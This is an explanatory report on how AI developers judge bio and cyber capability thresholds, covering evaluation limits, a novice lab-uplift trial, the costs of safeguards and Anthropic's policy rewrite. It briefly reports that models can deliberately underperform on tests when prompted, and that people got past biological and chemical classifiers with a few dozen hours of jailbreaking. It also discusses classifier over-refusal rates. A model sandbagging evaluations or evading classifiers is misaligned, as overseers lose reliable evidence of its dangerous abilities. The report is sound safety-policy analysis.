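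The November finding on AI research can be read in a similar way. By then OpenAI had already encrypted its most capable models, limited access to them and begun monitoring their reasoning and actions for cybersecurity reasons. These precautions also help against a model that might interfere with research, so the High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra probably required fewer new ones than it would have a year before. By contrast, the April 2025 framework would require OpenAI to halt development of a model rated Critical in biology until it had specified adequate safeguards, and in September it was still adding to the list of safeguards it might use. No developer has published a verdict that would clearly distinguish between the two explanations, such as a precautionary designation at a high threshold where the safeguards were burdensome, not yet built and useful for nothing else.

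Neither explanation fits AI R&D-4. Opus 4.6 was apparently close to the threshold, and Anthropic had already done much of the work that a crossing would have required, so both explanations predict a precautionary designation. Anthropic may have been more confident in its verdict than the log suggests, or it may have stopped believing that the threshold marked a real change in risk.

The thresholds also differ in what a company can demonstrate, and this fits the pattern of positive findings better than distance or cost does. OpenAI could let Astra attack a real browser in a laboratory, and both companies can watch how quickly their own research moves. Nobody can let a model help design a new pathogen to see whether it succeeds. If OpenAI requires that sort of evidence before it declares a model Critical in biology, it may have to wait until someone has used a model to make a weapon, although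 it had refused to wait for an attack at the High level.

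## What can test results show about a threshold?

In biology, developers can safely test only parts of the harmful task, or harmless tasks that resemble it. What they learn depends on how closely the test matches the threshold and on whether the model passes or fails.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A test result shows the least a model can do, because a model that fails a task might succeed with different prompts, better tools or more attempts. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw, in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. When a project called Naptime gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on its first attempt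 and all of them when it had several.

Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as extremely dangerous. They conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, because nobody has a method for telling whether testers have found everything the model can do. A model that narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous task might still learn what it lacks from material in the prompt.

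No developer could meet a rule-out standard that required proof about everything a model could ever do. For misuse, a developer only needs to know what attackers could get the model to do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle find this out, provided they are better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. The tests would then set an upper bound that holds only for a particular kind of attacker over a particular period.

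To get that advantage, testers can use helpful-only versions of the model or train it specifically in the dangerous skill. They lose the advantage if someone steals the weights, so a case that a model is safe also depends on the developer's security. Testers can probably outdo an amateur but may not outdo a state. Because states keep their abilities secret, testers don't know what level they have to beat. Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the tests of 2024 overlooked important threats or drew out too little of what models could do.

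The developer also has to test an ability that attackers need. If they can buy a component or hire someone for a step, the model's failure at that step won't stop them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) lists five abilities to check, including acquiring materials, troubleshooting protocols and releasing a weapon. A low score on one of them rules out that the model has crossed the threshold only if every plausible route to harm depends on that ability.

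Finally, the developer has to leave a margin for improvements after the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measured the effect of one such improvement, better scaffolding, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In late 2024, the best scaffolding from outside developers raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, a set of software engineering tasks, by almost 40% compared with the best model in a basic setup. The gap has since narrowed. Anthropic's old sixfold buffer was a margin of this kind, but a buffer only works if a model shows easier warning signs well before it becomes dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart object that the time between the two may be shorter than developers expect, or that one advance may bring both at once.

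### Necessary skills and whole tasks

Failing a test of a necessary skill is good evidence that a model falls short of the threshold, but passing means little because many harmless models pass too. Anthropic's rule-out tests work this way. Passing a test that comes close to the whole harmful task is good evidence of a crossing, because few harmless models pass it. But a dangerous model may still fail because the test is long and difficult, or because the testers did not work as an attacker would.

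Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has reached a threshold, and it gives the model an easy test of a skill needed to reach that threshold. Suppose also that 95% of models that have reached the threshold pass the test, as do 60% of those that have not. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 have reached the threshold, and 190 of them pass. Of the other 800, 480 pass. So 190 of the 670 models that pass have reached the threshold, or 28%. Of the 330 that fail, only 10 have reached it, or 3%.

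The company could instead use a hard test close to the whole task. If 30% of models that have reached the threshold pass it and only 2% of the others do, then 60 of the 76 models that pass have reached the threshold, or 79%. But 140 of the 924 that fail have also reached it, or 15%.

| Test | Pass rate, threshold reached | Pass rate, threshold not reached | Probability of a crossing after a pass | Probability of a crossing after a fail |
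|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, necessary skill | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
| Hard, close to the whole task | 30% | 2% | 79% | 15% |

Under the same invented cutoffs of 5% for the rule-out standard and 90% for the positive-evidence standard, a model that fails the easy test needs no new safeguards under either standard. A model that fails the hard test still needs them under the rule-out standard, because the 15% probability that it has crossed the threshold is above the 5% cutoff. A model that passes the hard test falls just short of the 90% cutoff, so the positive-evidence standard does not yet require safeguards and the company would have to look for more evidence.

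One test therefore can't serve both standards equally well. If the company makes a test easier, more of the dangerous models pass, so a fail becomes more informative, but more of the harmless ones pass too, so a pass becomes less informative. A more accurate test could avoid this trade-off. If 95% of dangerous models and only 2% of harmless ones passed, a model that passed would have a 92% chance of having crossed the threshold, and one that failed would have about a 1% chance. OpenAI came close to such a test in cybersecurity when it had Astra attack a real browser. In biology, a test that accurate would probably involve making something dangerous.

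The conclusion depends on the starting estimate as well as the test result. If the company had started at 50% instead of 20%, a fail on the easy test would still leave an 11% chance that the model had crossed the threshold, which is too high to meet the rule-out standard. Companies have reason to raise the starting estimate with each generation of models, so a result that was enough to rule out crossing for last year's model may not be enough for this year's.

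The Frontier Model Forum recommends relying on cumulative evidence because a single test is unlikely to be conclusive. More tests help most when they are independent of one another. If the model passed five easy tests, each as informative as the one above and unrelated to the others, the probability of a crossing would rise from 20% to 71%. If all five measured the same thing, it would rise only to 28%, as it would after one pass. In a post for METR (2026), one of the organisers of a large laboratory trial notes that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated, even across different fields. A long list of passes in a system card may therefore provide little more evidence than a single pass.

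A test of a necessary skill becomes useless once it is saturated, meaning that every new model passes it. A fail would be informative, but the company never sees one, and another pass doesn't change its estimate of whether the model has reached the threshold. Many written biology tests are now saturated. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored higher than any human expert on all four knowledge tests, as earlier OpenAI models had.

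Newer benchmarks set longer tasks, but models already do well on some of these too. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests tasks that combine biology with software, and leading models match or exceed expert performance on it. In a related experiment, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) has models design their own experiments in simulations of real laboratories, and the strongest model averages below 50 out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5's most common experimental error was accepting an explanation without running a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives. This error is evidence about whether a model could replace an expert, but a novice following a known recipe may not need the skill of designing such tests.

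Low scores can also mislead, because a model may notice that it is being tested and underperform on purpose. UK AISI found that models can sometimes do this when prompted.

### Novices in the laboratory

The threshold for known weapons is about what a novice can do with a model's help, so the closest safe test is to put novices in a laboratory. From June to August 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the largest such trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February.

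The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory methods. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet and 77 to use the internet and AI. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no protocols, so they had to work out what to do and which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group the samples came from.

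Participants in the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. At the start these included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had just put under ASL-3 as a precaution, and o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. The other group could not use AI, and the researchers blocked AI summaries in their search engines.

The five tasks modelled steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The first task was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The next three, the core tasks, were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The last was measuring RNA. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks.

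| Outcome | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The group with AI was 0.79 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. The differences on individual tasks weren't statistically significant either. But among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the AI group did significantly better at growing cells, 80% versus 63%.

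The researchers then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a person 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they got stuck. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* interprets the results as giving "some confidence that there was not a large effect". The pooled analysis supports that interpretation, but it is weaker evidence than the outcome the researchers had fixed in advance, because they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

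The trial left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants did not have to find materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project.

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory was too small to measure an effect. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees without laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 as well as the internet. Three of them succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without AI. After a second attempt, the reported totals were four and three, although the paper's account of individual attempts implies that only two people without AI succeeded. Experts also helped people who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap.

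Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that a trial should use a task that very few people in the control group can finish, since otherwise it has no room to show uplift. Active Site's trial had the opposite problem, because so few people finished in either group that one or two could have changed the result. Researchers may need to run repeated pilots to find a task of the right difficulty.

### What an inconclusive trial means

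Before the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Using the rates they observed without AI, they calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

That makes the trial a hard test in the sense of the illustration above. Suppose a significant result counts as a pass, and 5% of models with no effect would pass by luck, the usual allowance. If crossing the threshold means doubling a novice's odds, a null result lowers the probability of a crossing only from 20% to about 14%. If it means tripling those odds, the probability falls to about 7%. Both figures are above the 5% in the example.

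The trial gives a developer no reason to strengthen safeguards under the positive-evidence standard, and no grounds to remove them under the rule-out standard unless the developer considers an uplift of around 2.6 times acceptable. Anthropic had used 2.8 times as the acceptable limit in its planning trial for Opus 4, but that limit applied to scores on written plans, and nobody has established the equivalent limit for laboratory work. After the results came out in February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both kept their precautions for later models.

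The trial took a team of four more than a year of concentrated work, and the results appeared six months after the last session. By then, the models it tested were old. OpenAI released GPT-5 six weeks into the eight-week trial, and four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to METR. A company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

Money was a smaller obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, and adding another model for participants to use would have been fairly cheap. METR's post attributes the difficulty to a shortage of people who can run such trials. It proposes running them about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are still a good guide, and using the quicker tests on each new model in between. A developer would then release some models before knowing what a trial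 would show. That is tolerable if the developer can tighten the safeguards afterwards, but a company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back.

The post also recommends building safeguards before a trial shows that they are necessary, because the recent classifiers probably took months to develop. A company that started work only after a positive trial would have to wait for the trial result and then for the safeguards.

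### Do written tests exaggerate the danger?

Critics of the precautionary approach can point to the gap between laboratory results and almost all computer-based results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed. The effects on computer-based tasks are much larger. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study had 57 participants, ten of them without a scientific background.

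UK AISI found that people who used AI to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as people who had only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which usually overstates the effect. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% of the AI group succeeded, making them 2.7 times as likely to succeed.

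A good protocol does not guarantee success in the lab. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that information alone may not be enough for someone who lacks a laboratory or dangerous materials. Hong and colleagues suspect that benchmarks overstate models' abilities because experts write the questions in technical language, and that novices may not recognise a wrong answer. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Experts had also expected AI to help more than it did. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Virologists' forecasts were less accurate than those of people chosen for their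 forecasting record.

The strongest reply comes from a second look at the same trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and the think tank RAND reviewed participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a collection and then assemble them. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 as requesting the right ones. But many had requested a mix of right and wrong pieces. By their final attempt, 27 people were using the wrong pieces and four more were using the wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded. Twelve of those 29 (41%) did.

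Many of the failures therefore came before the steps that need manual skill. The models often gave wrong advice at this earlier stage, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle poorly written prompts better. The 41% probably overestimates what everyone could have done, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But the finding weakens the argument that a lack of practical skill will hold novices back however good the models become.

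In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, also writing for SecureBio, argue that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques, such as handling small volumes, in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. The trial supports part of this, since more than half the people without AI learned to grow human cells, a task that many had expected to depend on teaching by an experienced person. But only 7% of that group completed all three core tasks in eight weeks, so learning the separate skills was not enough for most people.

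Transformer also reports that UK AISI's internal studies found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had AI. Outsiders can't compare that finding with Active Site's result until the institute publishes the numbers. A repeat of the Active Site trial with current models would be the most useful new evidence. In a second survey, taken after the trial's results, the median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat. The reanalysis came after that survey and gives some reason to expect a higher share.

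### Does a framework need probabilities?

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer of MIRI also criticise how companies use test results. They reviewed five frameworks, mostly from early 2025, and object that several companies treat a model's measured ability as its real ability, and so use a lower bound as if it were an upper one. They think none of the frameworks properly allows for a test that misses a dangerous ability. Anthropic wrote that its ASL-2 protections were appropriate for its current models, when it could only have said that it believed they were.

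Collman and colleagues also worry about dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Anthropic had promised a compelling case that it was not overlooking any substantial threat, while admitting that it did not understand highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments. Collman and colleagues want companies to estimate the chance of having missed a danger, the chance that a test has failed to detect one, and the risk that remains after safeguards. None of the five frameworks set out a process for making these estimates.

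Part of the criticism is out of date or too strong. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which replaced the one the critics reviewed, treats test results as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. The precautions for Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent also allowed for tests having missed something. The criticism is more convincing at the higher thresholds, where Anthropic and OpenAI have cleared models despite admitting uncertainty.

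A developer could also reply that any probability would be a guess, since AI has no equivalent of aviation's accident records. Collman and colleagues think a guess is still worth publishing because others can criticise it and the company can update it. They point out that NASA publishes estimates of catastrophic failure. Parry and colleagues' survey shows that people can make such estimates, but that the numbers would be rough. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After respondents saw the trial results and one another's forecasts, the median fell to 0.2% and the range narrowed considerably.

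Respondents also adjusted their estimates sensibly in light of evidence. Asked to imagine a new trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they gave a median risk estimate of 0.7%. The fivefold uplift in the laboratory roughly doubled their estimate of the risk, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill.

Numbers like these would not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. In the illustration above, the conclusion depended on the starting estimate, the pass rates and the cutoff, and no company can measure the pass rates directly, because nobody has a collection of models known to have crossed. But a company that published all three would have to explain any change in them. At present, a developer can move from "cannot rule out" to "does not cross" by adopting a more optimistic value for any of the three, and readers of its system card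 could not tell which one had changed.

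## What does each kind of mistake cost, and how does that shape what developers declare?

The 5% and 90% cutoffs in the earlier examples were arbitrary. A company could choose its cutoff less arbitrarily by comparing the consequences of two mistakes: a false alarm, where it applies safeguards to a model that has not reached the threshold, and a missed crossing, where it does not apply them to a model that has.

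### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability that a model has reached the threshold, and *L* the expected loss if it has and the company adds no safeguards. Let *r* be the share of that loss that safeguards would avert, and *C* their cost. Without safeguards, the expected loss is *pL*. With them, it falls to *p*(1 − *r*)*L*, but the company incurs *C* whether or not the model has reached the threshold. Safeguards are therefore worth applying when *prL* > *C*, which means when *p* is above the break-even probability, *C*/(*rL*).

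As an invented example, suppose that safeguards avert half the loss (*r* = 0.5) and that the loss is 100 units. If the safeguards cost 1 unit, the break-even probability is 1/(0.5 × 100), or 2%. If they cost 20 units, it is 40%. The table shows the total cost of each outcome.

| Outcome | Cheap safeguards (*C* = 1) | Expensive safeguards (*C* = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold reached, safeguards on | 51 | 70 |
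| Threshold reached, safeguards off (a miss) | 100 | 100 |
| Threshold not reached, safeguards on (a false alarm) | 1 | 20 |
| Threshold not reached, safeguards off | 0 | 0 |
| Break-even probability | 2% | 40% |

Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has reached the threshold. If safeguards are cheap, it expects to lose 6 with them and 10 without them, so it applies them and announces that it cannot rule the threshold out. If they are expensive, it expects to lose 25 with them and 10 without them, so it requires evidence of a crossing before applying them, even though its estimate of the danger is the same.

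The rule-out standard corresponds to a low break-even probability and the positive-evidence standard to a high one. A company that acts at a 2% probability of crossing must be willing to raise 49 false alarms for every real crossing it guards against, while one that acts at 40% accepts three false alarms for every two real crossings.

This could justify asking for more evidence at the higher thresholds, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, because the safeguards there are more disruptive. But the harm is usually worse there too, which lowers the break-even probability. If the more disruptive safeguards protected against a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the figure would be 4%. So a company can justify a higher standard of evidence this way only if it believes that the cost of safeguards rises faster than the harm they prevent.

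### Guesswork, rivals and who pays

*L* is the hardest number to estimate. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases, expert judgement and comparable events to turn test results into an estimate of risk. Suppose AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates who could synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, a loss equivalent to roughly $100 billion. If safeguards costing $1 billion a year would avert half of that loss, or $50 billion, the break-even probability is 2%, the same as in the invented case.

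A different estimate of the death toll would change the answer. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several hypothetical levels of ability. That increase is slightly larger than the one in the bioterrorism estimate. But if each epidemic killed only 100,000 people, it would mean 1,200 extra deaths a year, a tenth as many, and the break-even probability for the same safeguards would be 20%. The bioterrorism figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. An epidemic in the survey's category could kill far more than 100,000 people, so these numbers don't show which death toll is closer to the truth.

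Formal methods make such guesses easier to compare but do not remove them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes that experts estimate uplift separately and then discuss their estimates. It also tries using language models as the experts.

The share of the loss that safeguards prevent, *r*, depends partly on other companies. If a rival offers an equally capable model without protection, an attacker can use that one instead. If this lowers *r* from 0.5 to 0.05, the break-even probability for the cheap safeguards rises from 2% to 20%. For the expensive ones it becomes 400%, so they would not be worth their cost even if the company were certain that its model was dangerous. If rivals copy the safeguards instead, one company's decision prevents more harm than its own models could cause.

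The formula also assumes that the same people bear the costs and the losses. The company bears most of *C*, through computing, staff time and lost customers, while the public would bear most of *L*. If a company counted only a quarter of the public's loss, its break-even probability would rise from 2% to 8% for the cheap safeguards and from 40% to 160% for the expensive ones.

Finally, a real company can apply safeguards while it gathers evidence, then decide whether to keep them. OpenAI did something like this with Astra, tightening its controls in August and reaching a firm conclusion 25 days later. Because temporary safeguards are much less of a burden than permanent ones, they are easier to justify when the probability that a model has crossed the threshold is low.

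### What a false alarm costs

The harm that customers notice is refused requests. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 classifiers, it warned that they might occasionally block legitimate requests. This can happen because a vaccine researcher and a weapon-maker may ask about the same pathogen. Anthropic exempts some users, which limits the harm, but somebody has to vet them.

Classifiers now use much less compute and refuse fewer requests. An early version increased compute by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which made it hard to use in a product. Its successor adds about 1% to compute, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. A probe that needs very little compute monitors Claude's internal activity in every conversation and passes only suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports a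 new refusal rate of 0.05%. On a service that handled 10 million requests a day, refusals would fall from 38,000 to 5,000 a day.

The safeguards also seem to have become stronger. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. A lower *C* and a higher *r* both reduce the break-even probability, so a company can now justify weapons classifiers at a probability too low to have justified the early version.

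Precautions in cybersecurity have been more burdensome so far. The Next Web put the computing overhead of OpenAI's safety monitoring at 20%. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because OpenAI monitors what agents do over long tasks as well as what users ask. False alarms are also harder to avoid, because a company testing its own software needs to find the same flaws as an attacker.

Some of the burden falls on the company itself. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite, describes it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal defence of the change. Staff had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, handle customers' complaints, judge requests for exemptions and get partners who offer Claude on their own platforms to run the same filters. He is unsure whether robustness to jailbreaks deserved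 the effort. He also worries that Anthropic's emphasis on protecting model weights, including its limits on outgoing data, drew attention away from less glamorous security work. If so, a false alarm can make a company less safe in other ways.

### What a miss costs

A company that fails to notice a model has crossed a threshold may give many people access to a dangerous model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records in its change log that, at the lower weapons threshold, the company worries more about universal jailbreaks than about theft. A jailbreak that spreads online could give many users a model without its safeguards, whereas few people could steal one.

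A company can add classifiers after release, so a miss of this kind may be brief. But it cannot recall stolen weights, which is a reason to strengthen security early, even when the evidence of danger is weak.

Safeguards avert only part of the loss, and people disagree about how much. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, commented under Karnofsky's post that someone could get a model to answer a forbidden question with about ten hours' work, which he considered a minor inconvenience to anyone seriously building a biological weapon. Another commenter objected that Habryka's example concerned a chemical weapon, which the classifiers did not cover. One of the people behind that jailbreak added that they had later got past the biological filters too, in roughly 40 hours, and that the flaw had since been fixed. Habryka acknowledged that he might be wrong. If his estimate is closer to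 the truth, *r* is small and the case for the precaution is weaker than the classifiers' test results suggest.

### The zone of ambiguity

The formula assumes that a company reports *p* honestly. But the company estimates *p* itself, and a high estimate can be very expensive under a strict policy. Anthropic cited this problem as one reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026.

Anthropic originally planned to apply its own safeguards when a model reached a threshold, and also to use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. The evidence turned out to be too weak for that. In biology, its models passed too many tests for it to argue strongly that the risk was low, but neither the tests nor a long laboratory trial it had supported could show that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

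Anthropic took precautions inside that zone but found that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action by others. The break-even formula accounts for the difference, because a 10% probability is ample reason for a company to run cheap classifiers on its own models but a much weaker reason for a government to slow down a whole industry.

Anthropic's old commitment to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards would also have become much harder to keep at the next thresholds. Anthropic had managed ASL-3 without excessive burden. The higher levels were largely undefined but seemed likely to require protection against state hackers, and the think tank RAND has written that its most demanding security standard is "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily meet them, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

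### Karnofsky's defence of the rewrite

Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic had declared that a model could help state programmes build new weapons, or could dramatically speed up AI research, its policy would have required it to pause or slow down alone. He thought this could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic with little benefit to the public. He does not think that the company made unreasonable calls.

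The pressure arose because the policy tied a factual judgement to a very costly pause. A company might believe that its model had probably crossed the threshold and also that pausing alone would do no good. Unless it invoked an exception, it could avoid the pause only by concluding that the model had not crossed. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for a year, so his testimony is not independent. But this pressure is unflattering for someone at Anthropic to admit, and his account fits the company's difficulty in ruling out the AI research threshold for Claude Opus 4.6.

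Karnofsky also argues that a pause would have failed as a warning. He expected a long period in which Anthropic could neither show that the risk was low nor convince others that it was high. He thought that people would mostly see a pause during that period as "crying wolf", and that companies not far behind would treat it as an opportunity. The policy now includes a similar argument, that if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. On this view, a pause by one company has a high *C* and a low *r* in the formula.

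Karnofsky argues that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. Anthropic's staff made real progress on jailbreaks because they could see how to meet the goal. The goals for the higher levels were so remote that staff seemed to be choosing between long shots and ordinary incremental work. The new policy replaces them with a public roadmap of goals that Anthropic can revise and will grade itself on. Karnofsky also expects the company's risk reports to be more honest, because an unwelcome conclusion no longer brings a penalty that the company considers unreasonable.

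### Did the rewrite solve the problem or reward it?

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They compared three options for Anthropic. It could have kept its commitment and paused, but it believed this would have left it unable to do useful safety research. It could have kept the commitment and used an exception in the old policy, which let it lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent ones. But that would have encouraged it to argue that its models added little risk. Williams and Freund preferred Anthropic's actual choice to drop the commitment and explain why.

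Williams and Freund still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, though they had already doubted it would ever pause. They feared that other companies would loosen their rules without publishing more in return. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggested easy promises that it could have made whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level. If the problem really is that no company can act alone, they added, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

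In a reply to Karnofsky, a commenter called aysja argued that if the threat of a pause tempted Anthropic to understate risk, that casts doubt on the company's ability to govern itself. Anthropic's answer, aysja wrote, was to "simply remove the consequences", which takes away the temptation but leaves the company free to release very unsafe models. Aysja also argued that the difficulty of measuring risk calls for more caution, whereas Anthropic had responded to it by giving up its red lines.

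Karnofsky replied that people often feel pressure not to admit things and that this does not prove a failure of governance. He also denied that a strict commitment is always safer than a flexible one. They disagree largely about whether Anthropic would have kept the old commitment when keeping it hurt the company. If it would have, the rewrite gave up a real protection; if not, the old policy mostly gave the company a reason to understate the risk.

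In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was not going to keep the promise and gave the company credit for saying so early. But people had relied on the promise, and Mowshowitz expected the company's new reasoning to become "a basically universal excuse" to go ahead whenever competitors seemed worse. Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy because it was unworkable, but he also thought others should hold the company to account for having made the promise.

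Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold is some evidence for both sides. The February version of that threshold kept the old policy's definition of a dramatic acceleration. Karnofsky expected a crossing under the old policy to mean a pause or a drastic slowdown, but under the new policy Anthropic could announce the crossing and carry on, unless its commitments about competitors applied. As Karnofsky had predicted, the company found it possible to declare a serious threshold met, but as aysja had feared, the declaration did not by itself require it to stop. The evidence is limited because Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February, and because it made the announcement in a share prospectus, where it had legal reasons to be candid with investors.

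### Do repeated precautions stop meaning anything?

A low break-even probability makes designations less informative. If a company applies safeguards whenever the probability is above 2%, readers learn from a designation only that the company puts the probability above 2%. Once every new model gets the same designation, readers can't tell from it whether the latest model is more dangerous than the last. OpenAI's and Anthropic's precautions in biology already work largely this way. People may stop paying attention to designations, even when a company later finds that a model really has crossed the threshold.

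A precautionary designation is a decision about safeguards, not a good measure of danger. A building inspector who requires fire doors everywhere isn't predicting a fire in each building. The designations also influenced other companies. Anthropic points out that some have adopted similar classifiers against biological weapons. Karnofsky found a benefit inside Anthropic too. Because the company had published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, staff who wanted to weaken one knew they would have to explain the change in the next update.

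This answer works only if the company publishes its view of the danger somewhere else. Anthropic now promises to acknowledge in its risk reports when it believes a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk because of competitors' models. Readers could learn more from such a statement than from another designation. But new models can come out within weeks of each other, much more often than the risk reports do.

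## What does a precautionary designation oblige a developer to do, and who can contest it?

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 suggested that a precautionary designation brings every duty that comes with reaching the threshold, since it required the company to act as though the model had passed it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework attaches duties to models that "reach" or "cross" a threshold, and has no rule for models that OpenAI only treats as having done so. Critics have accused both companies of leaving out a duty when they made a precautionary designation.

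### Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and committed "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". It promised that before training an ASL-3 model, it would describe both the dangerous abilities that would call for ASL-4 and the tests that would warn of them. When it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, its policy described those abilities in general terms but did not include the tests.

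A journalist argued at the time that Anthropic had quietly dropped the promise. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". Since October 2024, an ASL had been a set of safeguards rather than a class of model, and the policy no longer required Anthropic to define future sets in advance. The company's main list of policy changes did not mention the dropped promise, but a marked-up PDF linked from the same page did. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its policy whenever it liked, saying that the board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

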